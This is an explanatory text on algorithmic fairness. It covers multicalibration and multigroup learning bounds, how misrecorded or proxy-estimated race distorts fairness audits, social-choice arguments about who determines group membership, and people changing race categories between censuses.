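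The algorithm does nearly as well as the best single rule for a group, but a mixture of rules may do better. Blum and Lykouris give an example in which half of all applicants belong to group S. A lopsided rule for everyone is always wrong about group S and always right about the rest. A steady rule for everyone is wrong 20% of the time in both halves, and so is a rule for group S alone on its members. Without the steady rule, the algorithm learns to use the group S rule on its members and the lopsided rule on the rest, so only 10% of its decisions are wrong. Adding the steady rule raises the error rate to at least 15%, because the lopsided rule's errors on group S reduce its weight everywhere. Running a separate algorithm for each combination of memberships solves the problem but is impractical with many groups.

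A bank sees repayment only for the loans it grants, so Blum and Lykouris adapt the method by dividing applicants into blocks and having the bank lend to one random applicant in each block to learn the outcome. With a million applicants, each block has 100 people and the bound on extra errors becomes ten times larger, so the margin for a group of 10,000 rises from 2.6 points to 26. Two other versions have bounds that don't depend on the total number of applicants but worsen as the number of groups grows.

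### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a similar guarantee for probability scores, called multicalibration. A score is multicalibrated to a tolerance α if, for every group S in a chosen collection and every score value v:

|v − P(Y = 1 | score = v, person in S)| ≤ α

With a tolerance of 0.05, the repayment rate among women over 60 who score 0.7 must be between 65% and 75%. The same must hold for women, for people over 60 and for every other group in the collection. The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some scores may be shared by too few people to check.

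Calibration within a few large groups is a much weaker requirement than multicalibration. If 20% of a group repay their loans, a bank could give every member a score of 0.2, which is perfectly calibrated but hides the members who are very likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out if its collection of groups includes one that picks out those members, such as people who have held the same job for five years. The groups need not be defined by protected attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest including every large enough group that a certain type of computation can identify, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

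Overlapping groups cannot conflict here, because people's true probabilities are calibrated for every group at once. The learning algorithm moves scores towards them in steps:

1. Start with any score, such as the same value for everyone.
2. For each group and each score value, compare the score with the share of those people who had the outcome.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, move those people's scores to the observed share.
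4. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose that 1,000 applicants all have a score of 0.60, the tolerance is 0.05, and men repay at the same rate at every age.

| | Women over 60 | Younger women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Would repay | 90 (45%) | 210 (70%) | 300 (60%) |
| Score at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After the first correction | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
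| After the second correction | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The initial score of 0.60 is right for women as a whole, since 300 of the 500 would repay. It is 0.15 too high for women over 60, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.45. This correction leaves only younger women with a score of 0.60, and 70% of them would repay. The score is now 0.10 too low for the women who still have it, so the algorithm raises it to 0.70.

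The process must stop, because every correction lowers the scores' mean squared error. Among the people whose scores are corrected, the error falls by the square of the gap, which is 0.15² = 0.0225 for the older women and 0.10² = 0.01 for the younger ones. Over all 1,000 applicants, the two corrections lower the error by 0.0075. If the algorithm corrects only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1% of people, each correction lowers the overall error by at least 0.0001. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 10,000 corrections.

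Fairness constraints often reduce accuracy, but multicalibration need not reduce it much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing score can be made multicalibrated with an increase in mean squared error of less than 6α.

When the algorithm works from a sample, it could fit chance patterns, because each check depends on scores that earlier corrections produced from the same records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with techniques from differential privacy, which add random noise to each answer so that the algorithm can safely reuse the data. The number of records needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups. In general, no method can avoid a steep rise in time, because learning a multicalibrated score is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the same problem that makes subgroup audits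 hard.

### What multicalibration does not promise

A multicalibrated score can still produce very different error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. Nobody could have told the wet days from the dry ones in advance, so the forecasts were as good as they could be. If each city cancels outdoor events when the chance of rain is above 50%, city A cancels on both of its dry days and city B on none of its eight. The false positive rate is 100% in A and zero in B.

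Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. If a genetic testing company equalised false positive rates across the two populations, it could understate the risk for its Ashkenazi customers. Multicalibration instead requires the company to predict accurately within both populations and not to rely on ancestry alone.

Multicalibration is also judged against the outcomes in the data, whatever caused them. If past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, an accurate score will reflect the lower salaries. If the data contain nothing that distinguishes a group's qualified members, multicalibration cannot help them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified in such cases, and suggest that it could be applied to a score that is already multicalibrated.

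*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for false positive rates. The score must be multicalibrated for the groups, for the candidate rules and for their combinations. A second step then sets a cut-off for each person using one number for each group they belong to. Ten overlapping groups require ten numbers, whereas a separate cut-off for each combination could require 1,024. The second step needs no new outcome data, so an institution can change its fairness criterion without retraining the score. However, the institution must know each person's groups at the time of the decision, and the paper notes that US lenders may not use race in this way. The method also weights each group's gap in false positive rates by the group's size.

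Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cover the case where group membership must be predicted. Their method adjusts decisions to meet demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds for overlapping groups, but does not cover predictive parity. The further the membership predictions are from being multicalibrated, the more unfairness can remain.

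### How much data and computing the guarantees need

Recent work measures multicalibration error with a single number, ε. For each group, the gap at each score value is multiplied by the share of the population that belongs to the group and has that score, and the results are added. ε is the largest total for any group. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the starting error is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, from women over 60.

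*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with error ε takes about 1/ε³ records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Calibration for the whole population takes only about 1/ε², because predicting the average outcome for everyone is enough. For an error of 0.01, that is about a million records compared with 10,000, before constant factors. The hardest cases have about 1/ε types of person, whose chances of the outcome rise in small steps, and a few groups that make any coarse score fail. The algorithm must then estimate each type's chance to within about ε, which takes about 1/ε² records per type.

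If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, a sample size proportional to 1/ε² is enough, because the algorithm can estimate the average for each combination of memberships. This approach multiplies the required sample size by the number of combinations, which can exceed a million for 20 groups.

Multicalibration can be harder than ordinary calibration even when groups do not overlap. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows this for predictions made one person at a time, with just three groups whose membership can depend on the predictions themselves.

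The methods that first reached the 1/ε³ rate chose each score at random from a range, so the same person could get different scores on different days. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that a method can give each person a fixed score without needing more data. The best earlier method with fixed scores needed about 1/ε⁶ records.

These methods still go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for very large collections. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) replaces the list with a search procedure that returns the group that best fits a set of weighted records. This needs about d/ε³ records, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the collection of groups is. For groups defined by a points score on n attributes, d is n + 1. An algorithm with unlimited computing time could use about 1/ε³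 + d/ε² records, so when d is large, the search procedure needs more data than going through every group.

The same paper shows that, for some collections of groups, learning a multicalibrated score is easier than checking someone else's, which is discouraging for regulators. An auditor needs to find the group with the largest total error, but the score may be too high for a group at some values and too low at others. With ten score values there are 1,024 patterns of too high and too low, and Okoroafor's exact method searches once for each. He proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can even approximate the error in every case. A stricter version of multicalibration, which lets the auditor pick a different group for each score value, takes only 20 searches to check with ten values.

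The results are better for yes-or-no decisions. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that coming within ε of the best rule for every group takes about d/ε² records, where d is now the combined VC dimension of the groups and the candidate rules. Each group's gap is again weighted by the group's size. The search needs no extra data, because even an algorithm with unlimited computing time needs about as many records. But the search must cover groups and rules together, which Okoroafor proves can be computationally hard even when searching each collection separately is easy.

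The algorithm needs about d/(γ²ε²) records to guarantee, without the size weighting, that every group above a share γ of the population has an error rate within ε of its best rule's. For a margin of five percentage points and groups as small as 1% of the population, that is 4 million times d records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Fewer records are needed if each person belongs to at most k groups and those groups can be listed. For example, ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups, but each person belongs to only 1,024 of them. In such cases the algorithm only has to search the candidate rules, and it needs about (d + log k)/(γε²) records, where d now measures the rules alone. For the same margin and group size, the multiplier drops from 4 million to 40,000. Nobody yet knows whether searching over groups and rules separately can reach the best rate in general.

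## What if records disagree about which group a person belongs to?

The guarantees for overlapping groups apply to groups as recorded. If a hospital's files list a patient as white and she considers herself Hispanic, a score that is calibrated for the Hispanic patients in the files may not be calibrated for people like her. Such disagreements are common. Hanna and colleagues report that a person's recorded race can differ between records even within a single US jurisdiction. They also learned that the ProPublica journalists who analysed COMPAS did not know how Broward County had classified its defendants by race.

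### What "race" can mean in a dataset

Hanna and colleagues adapt the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of the things a column headed "race" may contain and the questions each can help answer.

| Kind of record | Where it comes from | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question with no set answers | Voting, social networks, choice of neighbourhood |
| Self-classification | A form with fixed boxes, such as a census | Population change, rates of illness |
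| Observed race | Another person's judgement | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice, health care |
| Reflected race | A question such as "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other physical features | The same questions as observed race |

Observed race suits most questions about discrimination because people discriminate according to what they perceive. A police officer deciding whether to search a car, for example, has usually not asked how the driver identifies. Observed race can depend on how much the observer learns about the person. Hanna and colleagues recommend using judgements based on appearance alone to study racial profiling, and judgements made after some interaction to study housing or workplace discrimination, where an accent or surname may matter.

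Choosing which record of race to use is harder for an automated lender, because nobody looks at the applicant. Observed race may still matter if earlier employers and landlords treated her according to it, since their treatment affects her income and credit history.

Institutions often use whatever record they can get. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares three ways of collecting data on group membership. Asking people probably gives the most accurate labels and gives them the most control, but many decline to answer. Paying someone to label people from photographs or text fills the gaps, but it is less accurate and too expensive for large datasets. Estimating group membership statistically is cheap and common, but it carries the greatest risk of error, and people may never learn that it happened.

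### How errors change a gap

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the bank's staff record a random 10% of each group as members of the other, recorded group A contains 900 people from A, of whom 540 were approved, and 100 from B, of whom 40 were approved. Its approval rate is 58%. The rate in recorded group B is 42% by the same arithmetic, so the gap shrinks to 16 points.

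Errors in recording group membership can also depend on the decision. The table shows what happens if staff wrongly record 10% of group B's approved members, or 10% of its refused members, as group A and record the rest of group B correctly.

| | Approved in recorded group A | Approved in recorded group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 20 points |
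| Random 10% of each group misrecorded | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 16 points |
| 10% of B's approved members recorded as A | 640 of 1,040 (61.5%) | 360 of 960 (37.5%) | 24 points |
| 10% of B's refused members recorded as A | 600 of 1,060 (56.6%) | 400 of 940 (42.6%) | 14 points |

When errors do not depend on the decision, the recorded gap follows a simple formula:

recorded gap = true gap × (a − b)

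Here a is the share of recorded group A that truly belongs to A, and b is the share of recorded group B that truly belongs to A. In the random case, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so the measured gap is 0.8 times the true gap.

The same error rate distorts the measured gap more when one group is small. If group A has 9,000 applicants and group B has 1,000, a random 10% error moves 900 people from A into recorded group B, where they make up half of the group. The 20-point gap then appears to be less than 10 points.

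Random errors in recording people's groups cannot create a gap in approval rates where none exists, but errors that depend on the decision can. If the bank approves exactly half of each group of 1,000 and staff record 10% of B's approved members as A, A's approval rate appears 5 percentage points higher than B's. An auditor therefore needs to know who recorded each person's group, and whether they did so before or after the decision.

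### The same driver, recorded differently

Disagreements between records can also help to detect discrimination. It is hard to tell whether an officer treats two drivers differently because of race, since the drivers usually differ in many other ways. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing stops of the same driver in which officers recorded different races.

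One study used records of traffic stops by the state patrols of Arizona, Colorado and Texas, and confirmed with all three that officers record race as they perceive it. About 17% of drivers had more than one stop, and officers disagreed about the race of 9% of those drivers. For three-quarters of the drivers they disagreed about, some officers had recorded the driver as white and others as Hispanic. The resulting sample had 54,170 drivers and 157,755 stops.

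The analysis estimates this equation for driver i at stop t:

y_it = α_i + βX_it + δr_it + ε_it

Here y is 1 if the officer searched the driver, r is 1 if the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic and 0 if white, X contains facts about the stop, and ε is random variation. The driver's baseline, α_i, accounts for everything about the driver that stays the same between stops. The main quantity is δ, the difference in the chance of a search when the record changes from white to Hispanic.

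The same driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when recorded as Hispanic (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.5). This difference is about 24% of the average search rate of 1.7%. In Arizona and Colorado, where the data include arrests, the same driver was also 0.4 points more likely to be arrested when recorded as Hispanic.

Something other than bias could explain this result only if it changed between stops and affected both the search and the recorded race. For example, if Hispanic officers were more likely both to perceive drivers as Hispanic and to carry out searches, the gap could appear even if no officer was biased. Poor light might also affect what officers see. The estimate stayed similar when Gera and Pierson controlled for the officer, the county, and the date and time of the stop. They did not control for the car or the driver's behaviour, which may also differ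 between stops.

The search could also have influenced the race the officer recorded. Searches make stops longer, which gives an officer more time to form an impression. Only Arizona records how long stops last, and there the gap was 0.6 points after controlling for length. But the search itself might still lead an officer to think a driver is Hispanic. Errors in recorded race would then depend on the decision to search, which would exaggerate the effect of perceived race on searches. Gera and Pierson think this is less likely, because people judge race extremely quickly. They add that it would still be a troubling bias, since officers would be associating being searched with being Hispanic.

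Deliberate misrecording would instead make the measured gap too small. Earlier research found that police sometimes record minority drivers as white to conceal how they treat them. Gera and Pierson excluded the periods when this seems to have happened. Their result covers only drivers whom officers recorded inconsistently, so the effect may differ for drivers whom every officer perceives the same way.

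### Children whose race investigators misrecorded

Gera and Pierson did not know how the drivers identified themselves. For *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), Baron, Doyle and colleagues had records of each child's race from both an official and the family. In Michigan, child protection investigators examine reports of abuse or neglect and recommend whether to place the child in foster care. They also record the child's race and can change the entry at any point in the investigation. The researchers linked 220,832 investigations from 2008 to 2017 to school enrolment forms, on which parents or carers state the child's race.

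Baron and colleagues report that investigators recorded the race of 8 to 9% of Black and white children differently than the children's families did. Most of these children were recorded as multiracial or "other", and investigators rarely recorded a Black child as white or a white child as Black. An audit that compares only children recorded as Black with children recorded as white would therefore be distorted mainly by leaving children out, rather than by putting them in the wrong group.

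Baron and colleagues measure unwarranted disparity, the gap in foster placement rates between Black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment at home. They focus on children who would be maltreated if left at home, for whom the disparity is the gap in true positive rates. Error-rate balance requires both this gap and the gap in false positive rates to be zero.

Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who went into care. But Michigan assigns cases to investigators in rotation, so different investigators receive similar cases, and some leave almost every child at home. The researchers used what later happened to the children these investigators left at home to estimate the risk in each racial group, counting a new investigation within six months as a sign of maltreatment.

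In the February 2024 draft, Black children in this category were 8.3 percentage points more likely than white children to enter care, based on race as the families reported it. The investigators' records showed 6.2 points of this gap, and another 2.0 points arose among children recorded as multiracial or "other". Misrecording therefore hid about 24% of the disparity. Children recorded as multiracial or "other" were fewer than a tenth of the total, so the gap was probably much wider among them. These estimates are imprecise. The 8.3-point gap has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

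The data do not fit the possible explanation that investigators hide discrimination by recording high-risk Black children as multiracial. Misrecorded Black children were slightly less likely than other Black children to enter care (3.2% against 3.7%) and, if they stayed at home, to face another investigation (13.8% against 14.3%). However, the data include only one entry for each child's race, so they cannot show whether an investigator changed it before or after deciding on care.

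It is also unclear which group the disparity harms. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care made children safer when the placement decision was close. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that the higher placement rate may protect Black children more than white children, in which case the white children left in dangerous homes are worse off.

Misrecording affects prison statistics too. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) compared agencies' records with mostly self-reported census data and concluded that federal figures have substantially underestimated the incarceration rates of white, Black, and American Indian and Alaska Native people.

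### Estimating race from names and addresses

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race. Auditors of car loans, for example, have to estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname s and area of residence g:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of group r's whole population that lives in area g. The sum runs over all groups. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.03% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people. Someone with that surname in that area has a 75% chance of being Black.

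The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used estimates of this kind in lending cases, beginning with an $80 million order against Ally Bank in 2013. Critics objected because they doubted that the estimates were reliable enough. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered allowing similar estimates.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied audits that assign each person their likeliest race and then use it in a regression, a statistical model that compares prices across groups while adjusting for other factors. In the simplest case, with no other factors, they show that the expected result for each estimated group is:

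(sum over true groups k of n_kj × β_k) / n_j

Here β_k is the average price in true group k, n_kj is the number of people from group k whom the method puts in group j, and n_j is the total number it puts in group j. Each estimated group's price is therefore an average over everyone put in it, whatever their true group. If white people pay the least and are the majority, the white people whom the method puts in other groups lower those groups' average prices and make the gaps look smaller.

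Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. They used a version of BISG that also uses first names. By their figures, of the voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as white. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a driver of the same age, sex and ZIP code with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than white voters.

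| | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The audit with estimated race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% and understated the gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters, whereas mixing alone would have reduced all three. After the researchers controlled for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each ZIP code, the gap for Black voters was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

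The errors depended on where people lived, because the method uses address. It tends to label white people in mostly Black areas as Black and Black people in mostly white areas as white. Premiums also depend on address. If they are higher in mostly Black areas, the method moves white people with high premiums into the Black group and Black people with low premiums out of it, which widens the estimated gap in premiums. Across 100 ZIP codes, Xin and colleagues found larger errors where the racial mix differed more from the state's. The part of the errors that this difference did not explain was still related to premiums.

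This test probably exaggerates the problem, because the assigned premium depends only on ZIP code, age and sex, while actual premiums also reflect driving records and credit, which vary among neighbours. The direction of the error also varies in other settings. Xin and colleagues cite studies of mortgages in which estimated race overstated gaps and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them.

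An auditor could report the range of gaps consistent with the available data instead of a single figure. A trusted third party could also hold people's self-reported race and run the audit without disclosing it to the insurer. Some researchers correct the estimates by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other observed characteristics. That assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers treated two Black applicants differently because of their surnames.

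### Who should decide which group a person belongs to?

The Michigan and North Carolina studies both used self-reported race as the benchmark. Statistical agencies often prefer it too. Census takers in the US judged people's race themselves until 1960, when the census began asking people to identify their own. The UK's Office for National Statistics justifies asking people their ethnicity by describing it as "something that is subjectively meaningful to the person concerned".

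Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's opinions into one decision, offers a more formal argument. In Kasher and Rubinstein's *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, each member of a society has an opinion about whether each person, including themselves, belongs to a group J. A rule turns these opinions into a list of members. Kasher and Rubinstein prove that only self-identification meets five conditions:

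- If everyone agrees about whether a person belongs, the rule follows their opinion.
- Two people whose positions in the pattern of opinions are the same get the same result.
- Gaining a supporter never costs a person their membership, and losing one never gives it to them.
- Whether a person belongs depends only on opinions about that person and on who else belongs.
- If anyone considers themselves a member, the group has at least one member. If anyone considers themselves a non-member, the group does not include everyone.

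Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, show that three of the five are enough.

The condition about self-described members and non-members is the most open to dispute. Kasher had earlier proposed starting with the people everyone accepts as members and repeatedly adding anyone an existing member accepts. This method meets the other four conditions. He did not think fairness always requires self-determination, for example in professional groups. Most people would agree that someone cannot become a surgeon just by claiming to be one.

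Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, do without that condition and find a range of acceptable rules. In a society of 101 people, for example, a person's view of their own membership might stand if at least s people, including that person, share it. Setting s to 1 gives self-identification, and setting it to 51 gives majority rule. Their fairness condition, symmetry, requires that swapping people's names not affect the result. A person's opinion of themselves can still carry extra weight, because the swap changes both who holds the opinion and whom it concerns. If every voter's opinion must count equally, only majority rule remains. Samet and Schmeidler return to self-identification by replacing symmetry with a requirement that outsiders' opinions about a group's members cannot affect who belongs.

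With three or more groups, self-identification follows from weaker assumptions. *Multinary group identification* (Cho and Ju, 2017) considers rules that put everyone in exactly one group. It requires symmetry and rules out placing anyone in a fixed group regardless of opinions. Its main condition is that membership of a group depends only on each person's opinion of who belongs to it, and not on which other groups they would put the rest in.

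Plurality voting, where the most popular group wins, breaks this last condition. Suppose seven people each say which group Ana belongs to. If three say J and four say K, she goes into K. If two of the four switch to L, she goes into J, although nobody has changed their mind about whether she belongs to J.

The proof shows that a single opinion must decide Ana's group. A set of opinions is decisive if she joins a group whenever exactly those opinions favour it. Cho and Ju show that the same sets are decisive for every group. If each opinion favours one of three groups, exactly one of the three resulting sets is decisive, because Ana must end up in exactly one group. So if two separate sets are not decisive, the set of remaining opinions must be, and combining the two cannot produce a decisive set. If no single opinion were decisive, then no combination of them could be, but the set of all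 opinions is decisive, so some single opinion must be too. By symmetry, it has to be Ana's opinion of herself, because if it were Ben's, swapping Ben's name with Carl's would make it Carl's.

This argument assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group. Cho and Ju note that many other rules meet the conditions if people can belong to several groups or none. Since 1997, US federal standards have let people report more than one race, so the theorem does not apply directly to American forms. The condition on irrelevant opinions also makes less sense when groups are related. If a club has ordinary and honorary members, people who support Ana's honorary membership presumably think she deserves at least ordinary membership, so their opinions are relevant to both.

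*Fairness in group identification* (2018) replaces symmetry with a weaker condition, that people in identical positions get the same result. Three other families of rules then remain possible, although simple further conditions exclude them. Cho and Saporiti add the requirements that nobody can gain by misreporting an opinion and that the result be efficient. Some of the rules that pass let one person or a small group decide for everyone. Self-identification would allow people to claim a group to get its benefits, and none of these results deals with that problem.

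Kasher and Rubinstein caution that their theorem does not necessarily support self-identification. They compare it to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that only a dictatorship meets certain conditions for combining preferences but is not an argument for dictatorship. Even someone who thinks self-identification should decide membership may need a different record to detect discrimination. If a driver identifies as white but officers take him for Hispanic and search him for that reason, an audit that uses his own answer will count this as a search of a white driver.

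## What happens to group comparisons when people move between groups?

Even when all records agree on a person's group, that group may be different next year. People grow older, become disabled, change gender or move to another neighbourhood, and some answer a census question about race differently the second time. These changes happen even if nobody is reacting to a decision rule.

To allow for movement, membership needs a date. Let G_t be a person's group on date t. Demographic parity on that date requires:

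P(D = 1 | G_t = X) = P(D = 1 | G_t = Y)

Suppose a bank approves 500 of 1,000 people in group X and 500 of 1,000 in group Y. Later, 200 approved people move from X to Y, and 200 refused people move from Y to X. The same decisions now give an approval rate of 30% in X and 70% in Y. Both groups still have 1,000 members, so a head count would not reveal the change.

An auditor who knows only that the bank met the criterion on the first date can therefore infer nothing about the second date. The number of people who moved limits how much the approval rates can change. If 6% of each group leaves and the same number of people join, each approval rate can change by at most 6 percentage points, and the gap between them by at most 12.

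### The composition effect

A composition effect is a change in a group's average caused by people joining or leaving the group, with no change in how anyone is treated. Suppose the bank approved 600 of 1,000 people in group X and 300 of 1,000 in group Y, and 200 people then moved from X to Y.

| | Approved in X | Approved in Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 30 points |
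| Movers had a 45% approval rate | 510 of 800 (63.75%) | 390 of 1,200 (32.5%) | 31.25 points |
| Movers had a 70% approval rate | 460 of 800 (57.5%) | 440 of 1,200 (36.7%) | 20.8 points |

In the second row, the movers had a lower approval rate than the rest of X and a higher one than Y, so their move raises both groups' rates. The bank could report progress for both groups without having changed any decisions. In the third row, the gap shrinks by almost a third for the same reason.

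Let m people with approval rate r move from X to Y, and let x and y be the groups' original rates and N_X and N_Y their original sizes. Then:

change in X's rate = m / (N_X − m) × (x − r)

change in Y's rate = m / (N_Y + m) × (r − y)

In the example, the gap stays at 30 points if the movers' approval rate is 48%. The gap widens if their rate is lower and narrows if it is higher. The same arithmetic applies to true positive rates if the sizes count only people who would repay, and to false positive rates if they count only people who would default.

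Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014) give an example in *America's Churning Races*. If a highly educated woman changes her reported race from A to B, average education rises in B and falls in A, even though nobody's schooling has changed.

### A new decision on the day the record changes

If the bank uses one cut-off for everyone, moving between groups changes the audit results but not the decisions. Some fairness methods use a separate cut-off for each group, and then the decisions change too.

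Suppose the bank equalises approval rates by lending to members of X whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 60% and to members of Y whose chance is at least 50%. An applicant with a 55% chance is refused as a member of X. If her record changes to Y, she qualifies with the same income, debts and credit history, as would anyone else in X whose estimate lies between the two cut-offs. If many people move, the bank has to recalculate the cut-offs to keep the rates equal, which changes decisions for people who never moved.

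Whether this is unfair depends on why the cut-offs differ. If disabled applicants have a lower cut-off because years of poor access to banks have depressed their scores, someone who became disabled last month benefits from a correction for something that never affected her score. But if the lower cut-off is meant to help with the current costs of disability, she has as good a claim to it as any other disabled applicant.

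### How often people change their answers

Liebler and colleagues compared individual records from the 2000 and 2010 US censuses, which the Census Bureau had linked using details such as name and date of birth. They excluded people whose answers came from a neighbour or whose race the Bureau had filled in. Of the remaining 161.7 million people, 9.8 million (6.1%) gave a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010. They estimate that the figure would be higher for the whole population, at 8.3%, because the groups whose answers change most were less likely to appear in the linked data. They expect only 0.2% to 1.2% of the links to join two different people.

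The table shows how much the rate varies among people who reported one race and no Hispanic origin.

| | Members in 2000 | Left by 2010 | Joined by 2010 | Members in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 124.8 million | 2.0 million (1.6%) | 1.4 million | 124.2 million |
| Black | 15.5 million | 573,000 (3.7%) | 403,000 | 15.3 million |
| Asian | 5.6 million | 265,000 (4.7%) | 241,000 | 5.6 million |
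| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1,046,000 | 322,000 (31%) | 319,000 | 1,043,000 |
| Pacific Islander | 153,000 | 52,000 (34%) | 55,000 | 155,000 |

Almost a third of the American Indian group left it between two censuses ten years apart, but the group's size changed by only 0.3%. Someone who compared the censuses without linked records would think its membership was stable. N-IUSSP's *Think race and ethnicity are permanent?*, a summary of the research, gives a stability figure of 53% for this group. That is the share of people in the group in either census who were in it in both, so people who joined lower the figure as well as people who left.

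Suppose a lender approves 50% of the people who stay in a group, 60% of those who leave and 40% of those who join. Based on the numbers above, this composition effect would lower the approval rate by about 6 points for American Indians and 0.3 points for white people, with no change in how the lender treats anyone.

Some of the movement between groups comes from changes in the census questions. The 2010 form added the instruction "For this census, Hispanic origins are not races." About 2.4 million Hispanic people switched from "some other race" to white, and 1.2 million switched the other way. Together, these switches make up 37% of all the changes.

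Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, linked the 2010 census to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey, for about 22.9 million adults. Between the census and their latest survey response up to 2019, 6.9% changed racial or ethnic category. About 98% of white people and 93% of Black people stayed in the same category, but about 14% of Asian people changed, roughly three times the rate between the two censuses. Some people gave different answers on the two forms within a single year, so time alone cannot explain the changes. People with lower incomes changed category more often.

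People can also change groups without changing how they describe themselves. In 2020 the Census Bureau began counting a Latin American origin written in the race question as a race. In the linked data, the number of Hispanic people recorded as having more than one race rose fortyfold, and about 80% of them had been recorded as Hispanic and white in 2010. Anders and colleagues left 2020 out of their main results for this reason.

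People outside the United States also move between groups. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* cites Australian data in which about 10% of the people recorded as Indigenous in 2006 had a different category or no answer in 2011.

### Is the change real or a recording error?

The effect on an audit depends on why the records change. Random errors in recording group membership mix the groups and make gaps look smaller. If people tend to leave a disadvantaged group when they prosper, the gap looks larger, because their success no longer counts towards the group's average.

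Saperstein and Penner (2012) argue in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* that the second process is at work. They used a survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 young people. After most interviews until 1998, the interviewer recorded the person's race as black, white or other. The recorded race changed at least once for 20% of the people. It differed between consecutive surveys in 6% of cases, compared with 0.27% for sex, which interviewers also recorded. People who had been poor, jailed or unemployed for a long time were more likely to be recorded as black afterwards and less likely to be recorded as white. The race people reported for themselves showed a similar pattern.

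Kramer, DeFina and Hannon replied that random errors in recorded race could produce this result. They set each person's 1979 race equal to the one reported in 2002, then switched 1.6% of the 1979 entries at random. Links between status and race were as strong in the simulated data as in the real data.

In *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*, Gullickson uses an invented population of 10,000 to show how recording errors can look like people changing race. One-tenth belong to a disadvantaged group with 20% unemployment, and the rest have 10% unemployment. Nobody changes race, but 1% of people have their race recorded wrongly at each date. The people who seem to switch are a random mix of the population, so about 11% of them are unemployed. That rate is higher than among people who stay in the advantaged group and much lower than among people who stay in the disadvantaged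 one. Unemployment therefore seems to make people more likely to enter the disadvantaged group and less likely to leave it.

In *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) object that the critics put errors into only one of the two surveys. When they spread the errors over both, the simulated link between unemployment and describing oneself as black fell to 0.37 log-odds, compared with 0.76 in the real data, and only 2% of the simulations matched the real figure. However, in their table, random errors gave a link of 0.33 between unemployment and being recorded as black by interviewers, close to the real figure of 0.32, so errors alone could explain that result.

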